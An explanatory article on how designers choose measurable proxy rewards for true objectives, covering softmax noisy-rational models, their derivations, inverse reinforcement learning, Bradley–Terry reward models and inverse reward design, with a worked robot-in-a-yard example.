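# How designers choose measurable proxies for true objectives: noisy-rational models of proxy selection

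## True objectives, proxies and the designer's problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a numerical score as it can. A designer writes the rule that produces the score. The designer's purpose is usually hard to put into code, so the rule scores something measurable instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software and is scored by the number of unit tests passed. The company wants software that works, and passing tests is only a sign of that. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, written as a function that scores outcomes, and the designer may be unable to state it. The *proxy* is the measurable objective that the designer gives the program instead.

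Noisy-rational models of proxy selection treat a designer's choice of proxy for a true objective as partly random. The designer is more likely to choose a proxy that serves the true objective well, but sometimes chooses a bad one. In the usual version, the softmax rule, the probability of choosing a proxy grows exponentially with how well it serves that objective.

Driving illustrates why designers need proxies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full score for a drive might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number, and a taxi firm, a regulator and a cyclist would combine them differently. In practice, researchers use simpler scores. Of the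 19 publications it reviews on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 rewarded particular ways of driving and not just the results of the drive. One penalised lane changes. Staying in lane often goes with good driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually described as *Markov decision processes*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five elements: the possible states of the world, the actions available to the learning program (the *agent*), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a *reward function* that returns a number for each step, and a discount factor that makes earlier rewards count for more than later ones. Some authors use a fixed number of steps instead of the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on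 the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot crossing a yard, a state could be the square of ground it stands on, an action could be a move to a neighbouring square, and the reward function could return a small negative number for every step on grass.

The *environment* is everything in the problem except the reward function. It matters which environment the designer had in mind. The *training environment* is the set of situations the designer thought of, or tested in, when choosing the proxy. The *deployment environment* is the set of situations in which the machine later works.

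A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Researchers in other fields call much the same quantity utility, fitness or negative cost.

Reward functions can take any form, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who model designers as noisily rational, keep to a simple one. They describe a trajectory ξ by its *features*, measurable properties such as the time taken or the amount of grass crossed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

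$$r(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Choosing a proxy then means choosing weights, and a designer who forgets a feature has in effect given it a weight of zero.

All of this assumes that a purpose can be expressed as a function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which it can. The paper considers a person's preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a record of observations and actions. A score for whole histories can represent those preferences exactly when they satisfy four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must never run in a circle. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides in equal proportion must not change the preference. Given a better, a middling and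 a worse gamble, some mixture of the better and the worse must be exactly as good as the middling one. Splitting the score into rewards for single steps requires a fifth axiom, which says that putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. A true objective that scores whole outcomes doesn't need the fifth axiom, but it does need the first. Noisy-rational models assume that designers satisfy the first axiom, which excludes a designer who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare.

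### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the designer's task as a search problem. Their designer was evolution. An animal learns from rewards that evolution has wired into it, while natural selection works on reproductive success, so they separated the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness* that scores its whole life. Fix an agent, a range of environments and a set of candidate reward functions. The best reward function is the one under which the agent achieves the highest expected fitness:

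$$\tilde r_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

In this formula, h is the history produced when the agent learns from the candidate reward r̃ in an environment picked at random from the range, and F is the fitness function. Researchers who automate reward design still state the problem this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot gripper. The gripper's reward combines closeness to an object, contact with it and the object's height, while the designer judges that reward by how reliably the trained robot picks the object up.

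Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the problem into the form that noisy-rational models use, which has four parts: a true objective, an environment, a set of candidate proxies (the *choice set*) and an agent model, which is the designer's expectation of what the machine will do with any given proxy. A proxy's *true value* is the average score, under the true objective, of the trajectories that the agent model predicts the proxy will lead to in the training environment.

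A proxy's formula affects its true value only through the behaviour it produces, so a proxy may look nothing like the true objective and still have a high true value. Many proxies will also have the same true value because, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out, countless reward functions can yield the optimal behaviour.

### Limited agents and limited designers

For many agents, some proxy works better than the true objective, even when the designer can write that objective down. Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, and the most successful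 penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but under them it ate too seldom.

An agent can achieve much higher fitness with a proxy reward than with fitness itself as the reward. In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues hid a worm at the end of one of three corridors and moved it each time the agent ate it. The agent could see the worm only from the same square. When the reward was the fitness itself, one point per worm, the agent got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with about 60 when it moved at random. With the best reward found, it ate about 409. That reward put nearly seven times as much weight on doing things the agent had not done recently as on eating. The best reward can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, because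 the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates.

A reward that differs from the designer's objective can help by making up for something the agent lacks. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the agent see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. Eight steps were always enough to find a route to the worm, and an agent that could plan that far did as well with the designer's own objective as its reward as with any other. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, a different reward helped, in some cases by as much as two extra steps of foresight would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit always disappears for an agent without limits. Results from a few small grid worlds do not establish that, but the reasoning is plausible because an unlimited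 agent can already maximise the true objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer as the limited party, so the proxy differs from the true objective because people make mistakes. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her proxy works well in a training environment that contains both. The deployment environment also contains lava, which Alice never thought about and so never penalised, and the robot may drive straight into it.

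A proxy can depart from the true objective because the designer deliberately compensated for a weak agent or because the designer made a mistake, and someone who sees only the proxy cannot always tell which. The lane-change penalty could be either. Noisy-rational models account for deliberate compensation through the agent model and for mistakes through randomness in the designer's choice. If the agent model leaves out a weakness that the designer knew about, sensible compensation will look like a mistake.

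In applied work, the measure used to judge proxies tends to be a proxy itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small study in which two of its authors rated simulated humanoid robots on walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A benchmark score may therefore not match the true objective, unlike the fitness function in the evolutionary experiments, which was the true objective by stipulation.

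### The yard

A stripped-down version of Alice's problem is enough to work the models through with numbers. A robot stands at one side of a yard and has a target on the other side. It can go round by a dirt path, which takes longer, or straight across the grass. The choice set contains three proxies:

- The *dirt proxy* rewards arrival, with a small charge for time and a large one for grass crossed. The robot takes the dirt path.
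- The *grass proxy* rewards arrival and charges only for time. The robot crosses the grass.
- The *idle proxy* charges for every move and, through an oversight, gives nothing for arrival. The robot stands still.

There are four possible designers, each with a different true objective. The table gives each proxy's true value to each designer, on an arbitrary scale.

| What the designer wants | Dirt proxy | Grass proxy | Idle proxy |
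|---|---|---|---|
| Grass spared | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Grass spared and lava avoided | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Does not care | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A designer who wants the grass spared still gets 2 from the grass proxy because the robot at least arrives. The row for grass and lava matches the row for grass alone because the yard has no lava. Those two designers want different things, but their objectives give the same score to anything the robot can do in this yard.

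### Two distributions and two directions

Two probability distributions are involved here, and they are easy to confuse because both are defined over reward functions, often over the same list of possible weights.

The *prior* over true objectives represents an observer's uncertainty about what the designer wants. It assigns a probability to each row of the table before the observer has seen any proxy. The distribution over proxies given a true objective represents the designer's unreliability in pursuing that objective. It assigns a probability to each of the three proxies in the objective's row.

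An observer can be very uncertain about the true objective but not about which proxy the designer would choose for a given objective, or the reverse. If the observer knows that the designer wants speed, the prior puts all its probability on one row, but the designer may still give the agent the idle proxy by mistake. If the designer never makes mistakes but is a stranger, the choice of proxy within each row is as reliable as it could be, but the observer still has no idea which row applies. Marklund and colleagues separate the two uncertainties by treating the true objective as a random quantity, because the agent does not know it, and the proxy as a second random quantity whose distribution may depend on the first. They leave open how good the designer is at choosing a proxy, which a noisy-rational model specifies with a definite rule.

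The rule can be used in two directions. The forward use starts from a known true objective and predicts how often designers will choose each proxy. It requires no prior, and an experimenter can check it by giving people an aim and counting the proxies they choose. The backward use starts from the proxy a designer chose and infers what the designer wanted, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call inverse reward design. It requires a prior, because the observer has to combine how probable each true objective makes the proxy with how probable that objective was to begin with. In the yard example, the forward use stays within a row and the backward use compares the entries in a column. Both uses still need a formula that turns a row of true values into a row of probabilities.

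## Noisy rationality: where the softmax rule comes from and what it says

The softmax rule turns a row of true values into a row of probabilities in two steps. It multiplies each true value by a number β and raises e to the result, which gives every proxy a positive weight. It then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) = \frac{e^{\beta V(\tilde r)}}{\sum_{\tilde r'} e^{\beta V(\tilde r')}}$$

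Here r* is the true objective, r̃ is a proxy and V(r̃) is its true value. The *normalising constant* in the denominator sums over the whole choice set. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the choice depends on value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this rule to model designers. Economists call it the multinomial logit, and AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, after a physics formula for how often a system occupies states of different energy.

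In the yard, the three proxies have true values of 3, 2 and 0 for the designer who wants the grass spared. With β = 1, the weights are e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 28.5, gives the middle row of this table.

| β | Dirt proxy | Grass proxy | Idle proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 2.64 |
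| 3 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 2.95 |

At β = 0 the designer is equally likely to pick any proxy. As β grows, the probability of picking the best proxy approaches one, though no proxy's probability reaches zero. Each extra point of true value multiplies a proxy's odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

### β and the scale of values

β always appears multiplied by a true value, so choices can reveal only the product. If someone rescored the yard as 30, 20 and 0 and cut β from 1 to 0.1, every probability would stay the same. An observer who watches a designer pick the dirt proxy 95% of the time can't tell whether the designer is very reliable and cares a little about grass, or is less reliable and cares a lot.

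A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the scale of the reward is fixed. In the reward-inference experiments in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) fix the scale by considering only weights whose squares add up to one. A different convention would give the same designer a different β. In the slides for *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan calls β a "hacky hyperparameter", meaning a number that researchers set by hand because the theory does not supply it, and proposes inferring it together with the person's goal. Setting β wrongly distorts what an observer infers about the true objective.

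Choices can also look random because of the objective itself. In the yard example, a designer who does not care how the robot behaves values all three proxies at 3, and so picks each with probability one third at any β.

### Small mistakes and large ones

Under the softmax rule, the worse a mistake is, the less often a designer makes it. By contrast, a designer with a fixed error rate might miss the best proxy 29.5% of the time and pick one of the other two at random. This designer chooses the dirt proxy with probability of about 0.705, the same as under the softmax rule with β = 1. But the fixed-rate designer chooses the grass and idle proxies with probability 0.147 each, compared with 0.259 and 0.035 under the softmax rule, and so leaves the robot standing still about four times as often.

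Each pattern fits some kinds of mistake. A designer who runs the robot once will notice if it doesn't move, and will probably fix the reward, but it is easier to miss the robot crossing a little grass. Testing therefore produces roughly the pattern that the softmax rule predicts, at least for faults that show up in the training environment. But untested typing errors, such as an accidental minus sign, are about as likely when the result is disastrous as when it is minor.

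Researchers can combine the softmax rule with a fixed error rate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained programs on people's choices between short video clips, assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time and follows the softmax rule otherwise. In the yard example with β = 3, the same mixture raises the probability of the idle proxy from about 1 in 8,500 to about 1 in 30, while the dirt proxy's probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.89. A small fixed error rate has little effect on the probabilities of common choices but greatly raises those of rare ones, so it matters most for estimating how often designers make severe mistakes.

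### Luce's choice axiom

The oldest general argument for the rule comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom usually called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options must be the same whatever other options are available. If a designer picks the dirt proxy 2.7 times as often as the grass proxy when the idle proxy is available, the ratio must still be 2.7 when the idle proxy is unavailable.

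The derivation starts by choosing one option as a reference, say the idle proxy, and defining each option's strength as how many times more likely it is to be chosen than the reference. With β = 1, the strengths are 20.1 for the dirt proxy, 7.4 for the grass proxy and 1 for the idle proxy. The axiom guarantees that these ratios hold in every choice set, so an option's probability is always its strength divided by the sum of the strengths in the set. Writing each strength as e raised to some number gives the softmax form.

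That number need not be related to true value. For example, a designer might pick each proxy with a probability proportional to its true value, which gives 60% for the dirt proxy, 40% for the grass proxy and 0% for the idle one. This designer also keeps the ratio between dirt and grass fixed, and so satisfies the axiom without following the softmax rule. To exclude such designers, we must also assume that only differences in value matter. Adding 10 to every true value in the row changes the proportional designer's probabilities to 37%, 34% and 29%, although nothing about the yard has changed. Under the softmax rule, the addition multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. The exponential is the only smooth function of value with this property. The extra assumption is reasonable because a scale of value built from preferences between gambles has no natural zero.

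Luce's axiom describes a pattern in choices but not what produces it. The pattern is also hard to check. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original argument requires data from every possible choice set, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect. With ten proxies, an experimenter would have to restrict designers to each of 1,013 choice sets of two or more proxies in turn. The paper supplies a condition that works with whatever choice sets an experimenter has. The axiom also has a known class of exceptions. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that it gives odd results when some options are near-duplicates.

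### Random errors of judgement

A second derivation assumes a designer who always picks the proxy that looks best but misjudges how good each one is. Each estimate is the proxy's true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent and all follow the same *Gumbel distribution*, the designer's choices follow the softmax rule exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and it often describes the largest of many random numbers. The wider the spread of errors, the lower β is. At β = 1, the standard deviation of each error is about 1.28 points, more than the one-point gap between the dirt and grass proxies.

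This is a believable account of part of a designer's work. An engineer tries each candidate reward a few times, watches the robot and forms an impression that may be wrong. The two conditions on the errors are harder to justify. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should follow this distribution. They also cite proofs by Daniel McFadden and John Yellott that, if the errors are independent and add to the values, no other distribution yields the rule. Independence is doubtful too. The dirt and grass proxies both penalize time, so a designer who misjudges how the robot will respond to that penalty will misjudge both proxies.

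The shape of the errors matters more when the gap between two proxies is larger. If bell-curve errors of the same spread replace the Gumbel errors, the probability of preferring the dirt proxy to the grass proxy, with only those two available, falls from 0.73 to 0.71, a difference too small for any realistic experiment on designers to detect. But for two proxies ten points apart, the chance of picking the worse one is about 1 in 22,000 with Gumbel errors and about 1 in 57 million with bell-curve errors. The softmax rule's predictions about close calls are therefore fairly robust, but its predictions about very bad choices depend on the Gumbel shape, which its users assume for mathematical convenience.

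### Maximum entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all the options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Suppose an observer knows only the average true value that a designer achieves. Many distributions over proxies are consistent with that average. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes brought from information theory into statistical physics in 1957, is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favor some proxies in a way that the average does not justify.

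Finding that distribution means maximising the entropy subject to two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and the average value must be the known figure. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint and sets the derivative for each pᵢ to zero:

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \beta V_i - \mu = 0$$

Solving for pᵢ gives pᵢ ∝ e^(βVᵢ), which is the softmax rule. β is the multiplier on the average, and μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the yard example, an average of 2.64 corresponds to β = 1, as in the table.

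Jeon and colleagues give this derivation a more psychological reading. Their chooser is a *satisficer*, someone who settles for an option that is good enough, and on average gets within a margin ε of the best available value. A larger ε means a lower β. In the yard, β = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 0.36 points. Maximum entropy gives an observer who knows very little a good reason to adopt the softmax form, but it is not evidence that designers, even satisficing ones, choose this way. For example, a designer who comes across the candidates in random order and accepts the first proxy that reaches a true value of 2 picks the dirt and grass proxies half the time each and never the idle proxy, for an average of 2.5. The softmax rule with the same average picks dirt with probability 0.63, grass with 0.30 and idle with 0.07.

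### Costly information

Matějka and McKay derive the rule from a designer's incentive to stop investigating. Their decision maker knows which options exist but not what each is worth, and can learn more before choosing. Each unit of information lowers the decision maker's utility by λ, where information is measured as the average fall in the entropy of their beliefs. For example, if a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions and each question lowers utility by a fixed amount, the expected loss is proportional to the expected number of questions. For a designer, the questions could be test runs.

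Someone who investigates as efficiently as possible never pays to distinguish two situations that would lead to the same choice. The cost of investigating therefore depends only on how closely the final choice tracks the true values. Maximising the average value of the choice minus that cost gives

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) = \frac{P_0(\tilde r)\, e^{V(\tilde r)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\tilde r'} P_0(\tilde r')\, e^{V(\tilde r')/\lambda}}$$

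This is the softmax rule with β = 1/λ and an extra factor, P₀, the *base distribution*, which is the probability of choosing each proxy before its actual value has any influence. When all the options look alike in advance, P₀ is uniform and the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax rule.

The base distribution can outweigh value. If a designer's earlier projects all rewarded speed, the base probabilities might be 0.2 for the dirt proxy, 0.7 for the grass proxy and 0.1 for the idle proxy. With β = 1 and the same true values as before, the designer picks the grass proxy 56% of the time and the dirt proxy only 43%, although the dirt proxy is better. Raising β to 3 increases the dirt proxy's share to 85%. In the original theory, the decision maker's earlier beliefs and λ determine the base probabilities, but a researcher who applies the formula to designers usually has to supply them.

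Of the four derivations, this one comes closest to describing how someone designs an objective. Testing takes time, habits from earlier work shape what a designer tries, and people check more carefully when more is at stake. Matějka and McKay's formula captures the last point, since doubling every value has the same effect as halving the cost of information. The derivation still idealises the designer heavily. It assumes that the designer plans the investigation perfectly, which is harder than choosing a proxy, and is aware of every option, whereas an engineer may never have thought of a particular reward.

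The exponential also depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, other cost functions can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random errors to values. Costly information is therefore a good reason to expect designers to choose better proxies more often and familiar ones to have an advantage, but a weaker reason to expect the exact softmax curve.

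### Inferring rewards from actions

AI researchers used the softmax rule to interpret behaviour well before they applied it to designers. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out someone's reward function by watching what they do. Too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. A method that assumes perfect behaviour also produces no sensible result when the person makes a mistake. A noisy-rational model treats mistakes as improbable instead of impossible, and a prior helps to choose among the remaining reward functions.

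Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to single actions. In state s, an expert with reward function r takes action a with probability

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The expert's policy does not change over time, so the probability of a record of behaviour is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Multiplying that product by the prior and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function after seeing the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir justify the exponential briefly, saying it is "easy to reason with" and matches their assumption that the expert favours actions of higher value.

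They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had not quite finished learning the task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards substantially better than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Neither expert's errors came from softmax noise, so the result suggests that the rule can be useful even when it is only roughly right. However, both experts were close to optimal, which made the test easier.

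### Inferring rewards from whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to entire trajectories. They looked for the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the observed behaviour. Where each action has a certain result, the answer is

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi')}}$$

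where w · φ(ξ) is the trajectory's reward, the weighted sum of its features. There is no separate β, because multiplying all the weights by a constant does the same job.

Applying the softmax to actions rather than trajectories changes the predictions even when the environment is deterministic. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. If drivers choose among whole routes, each route has a probability of one third. If they choose at each junction, they take the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, because the two overlapping routes share the probability of a single first turn. The action-based model can even make the best policy less probable than a worse one if the best policy passes through more forks.

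The trajectory model predicted real driving modestly better than the action-based model. The team collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. The trajectory model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the action-based model and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route. The two models differed more in the probability they gave to the route the driver took, which was nearly three times as high under the trajectory model, on a geometric average.

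Random environments make the trajectory model harder to use. The exact version fixes the result of every chance event in advance, applies the formula above to each of the resulting worlds and averages over them. That is usually too much to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore approximated it by multiplying the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of the chance events along the way:

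$$P(\xi \mid w) \approx \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Z(w) is the normalising constant. The approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant is the same however the chance events turn out.

When chance matters more, the approximation predicts that people will favor gambles. Suppose a driver can take a ring road with a certain return of 2, or a bridge that is open half the time, for a return of 4, and closed half the time, for a return of 0. Both choices have an expected return of 2. The action-based model averages over chance outcomes before applying the exponential, so it predicts an even split. The approximate trajectory model applies the exponential first. This gives the bridge a weight of ½e⁴ + ½e⁰ ≈ 27.8, compared with e² ≈ 7.4 for the ring road, so the model predicts that the driver will take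 the bridge 79% of the time. The exact version gives an even split here. An observer who used the approximation and saw drivers divide evenly would wrongly conclude that they disliked the bridge. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), a later paper by the same team, extended the approach to random environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the softmax rule to model both the robot and the designer. Their agent model is Ziebart and colleagues' distribution over trajectories, with the proxy's weights in place of w, so the designer expects the robot to be good but imperfect at maximising the proxy. The designer then chooses a proxy according to the softmax rule over true values. A proxy's true value is already an average over the trajectories the designer expects, so a designer in this model does not favour a proxy just because it has a small chance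 of a very good result.

Jeon and colleagues showed that many other kinds of evidence fit the same pattern, including spoken instructions, physical corrections and the decision to switch a robot off. For each kind, a researcher has to specify what the person could have chosen instead and what robot behaviour each option stands for. This breadth helps explain why noisy rationality is the typical assumption in reward inference, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe it in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also list human habits that the assumption leaves out, such as giving too much weight to the near future and being too optimistic. These systematic errors repeatedly push choices in one direction, and no value of β reproduces them.

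### Comparisons between two options

With only two options, the softmax rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, before Luce's more general version. The model gives each item a positive strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

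Only the difference between the rewards matters. If the grass-sparing designer watches the robot take the dirt path and then cross the grass, the model with β = 1 predicts a 73% chance that the designer will prefer the dirt path.

The Bradley–Terry formula is the standard basis of *reward models*, which predict which of two answers from a language model a person would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect pairs of answers and record which one people preferred. They alter a language model so that it outputs a single number for each answer, then adjust it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula. Finally, they train another language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is therefore a proxy that developers fit to people's choices instead of writing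 by hand.

The random-environment problem does not arise for text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a decision process in which each action adds a word or part of a word to the text so far, with a completely predictable result. The softmax rule's other limits remain. For example, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of the predicted preferences, so the data cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) justifies the model by the simple training procedure it allows, but does not treat it as a full account of why preferences vary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from answers with random scores, under particular assumptions about the scores' distribution, much as Gumbel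 errors yield the general rule.

Researchers also have to decide what quantity goes into the exponent. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robots from human preferences, addresses an objection that Knox and others raised in 2024. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching its goal, and a person compares two clips in which it doesn't get there, one where it moves towards the goal and one where it moves away. Both clips contain zero reward, so a Bradley–Terry model built on the sum of rewards gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, while most people would prefer the first. *RoDiF* therefore replaces the reward with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the person's expected result from that state.

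## Inferring the true objective from the proxy: inverse reward design

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the softmax rule in reverse, treating the proxy as evidence about the true objective rather than as its definition. The observer infers the true objective from the proxy, the training environment, the choice set, the agent model and a prior over true objectives. The observer is usually the robot itself, which can then use what it infers in environments the designer never considered.

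### From a proxy to a posterior

The calculation starts with the behaviour the designer expects, which follows Ziebart and colleagues' distribution over trajectories with the proxy's weights, w̃. Averaging the trajectories' features, weighted by the trajectories' probabilities, gives the proxy's *expected features*, φ̃. For example, a robot that takes the dirt path nine times in ten and otherwise crosses four squares of grass has an expected grass count of 0.4.

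A designer whose true objective has weights w* values the proxy at w*·φ̃, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The softmax rule turns that value into a probability of choosing the proxy:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}$$

Z(w*) is the normalising constant. Bayes' rule then multiplies this probability by the prior for each candidate objective w:

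$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The proxy's weights enter the right-hand side only through the expected features, so two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in the training environment support the same conclusions, even if one penalises lava and the other rewards it. The true objective can also have a different form from the proxy. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues asked simulated designers only about proxies that were weighted sums of features, and still inferred true objectives with hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

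### What the model assumes about the designer

The model assumes that the designer knows the true objective well enough to tell better behaviour from worse. If Alice, the engineer in the original example, judges the robot's behaviour by a standard she would later reject, the inference recovers the standard she used.

Alice must also foresee how the robot will behave under each proxy. Designers often find this out by running the robot, so this assumption is more believable for the proxies she tried than for the others, but the normalising constant includes both.

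The model also assumes that Alice judges a proxy only by what happens in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, a lava penalty would make no difference there, so the observer learns nothing from a missing penalty. This assumption can also lead the observer to ignore good evidence. Suppose Alice did think about lava, decided that the robot could cross it safely, and deliberately set its weight to zero. Her proxy would be the same as if she had forgotten about lava, and an observer who assumed a lava-free training environment would treat the two cases alike. The observer therefore needs to know which situations the designer had in mind, which the code for a reward function rarely records.

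The last premise is that the designer errs at random, and less often when the error would have worse consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a relatively simple model of error and leave systematic errors to future work.

The observer also needs suitable assumptions about the choice set, which affects the normalising constant, and a prior that includes something close to the true objective. For instance, if the robot's only features were the red, green and blue values of each square, a weighted sum of them probably could not express what Alice wants, so inference could not recover it.

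### The yard, read from proxy to objective

In the yard example, an observer sees that the designer chose the dirt proxy. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the four true objectives and sets β to 1. The table shows the probability that the designer would choose the dirt proxy under each objective, and the resulting posterior. The last column shows what the posterior would be if the observer left out the normalising constant and used only the exponential of the dirt proxy's true value.

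| What the designer wants | Prior | Probability of choosing the dirt proxy | Posterior | Posterior without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass spared | 0.25 | 0.705 | 0.352 | 0.297 |
| Speed | 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| Grass spared and lava avoided | 0.25 | 0.705 | 0.352 | 0.297 |
| Does not care | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.166 | 0.297 |

If the only candidate objectives were speed and sparing the grass, observing that the designer chose the dirt proxy would raise the probability of sparing the grass from 0.5 to 0.705/(0.705 + 0.259) = 0.731. The increase is modest because at β = 1 a designer who wants speed picks the dirt proxy about a quarter of the time. With β = 3, the probability of sparing the grass would rise to 0.953.

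The proxy does not help the observer decide whether a designer who wants the grass spared also wants lava avoided. The designer would choose the dirt proxy with probability 0.705 under either objective, so the odds between the two objectives stay the same as in the prior. An observer who initially believed that one in ten grass-sparing designers also wants lava avoided would still believe that after seeing the proxy. The probability of the lava-avoiding objective does rise from 0.25 to 0.352, but only because that objective also includes sparing the grass.

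This conclusion about lava does not depend on β, or even on the softmax rule. Any rule under which designers consider only behaviour in the training environment gives each proxy the same probability under both objectives. Inverse reward design therefore needs weaker assumptions to protect a robot from unforeseen hazards than to distinguish sparing the grass from speed, which requires a definite error rate.

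The normalising constant is needed to distinguish the grass-sparing designer from an indifferent one. Both value the dirt proxy at 3, so without the constant the two objectives tie. But the indifferent designer also values the other two proxies at 3, and so picks the dirt proxy only a third of the time, compared with 70.5% for the grass-sparing designer. Dividing by the constant makes the grass-sparing objective about twice as probable as indifference. The one-third figure depends on the choice set having three proxies.

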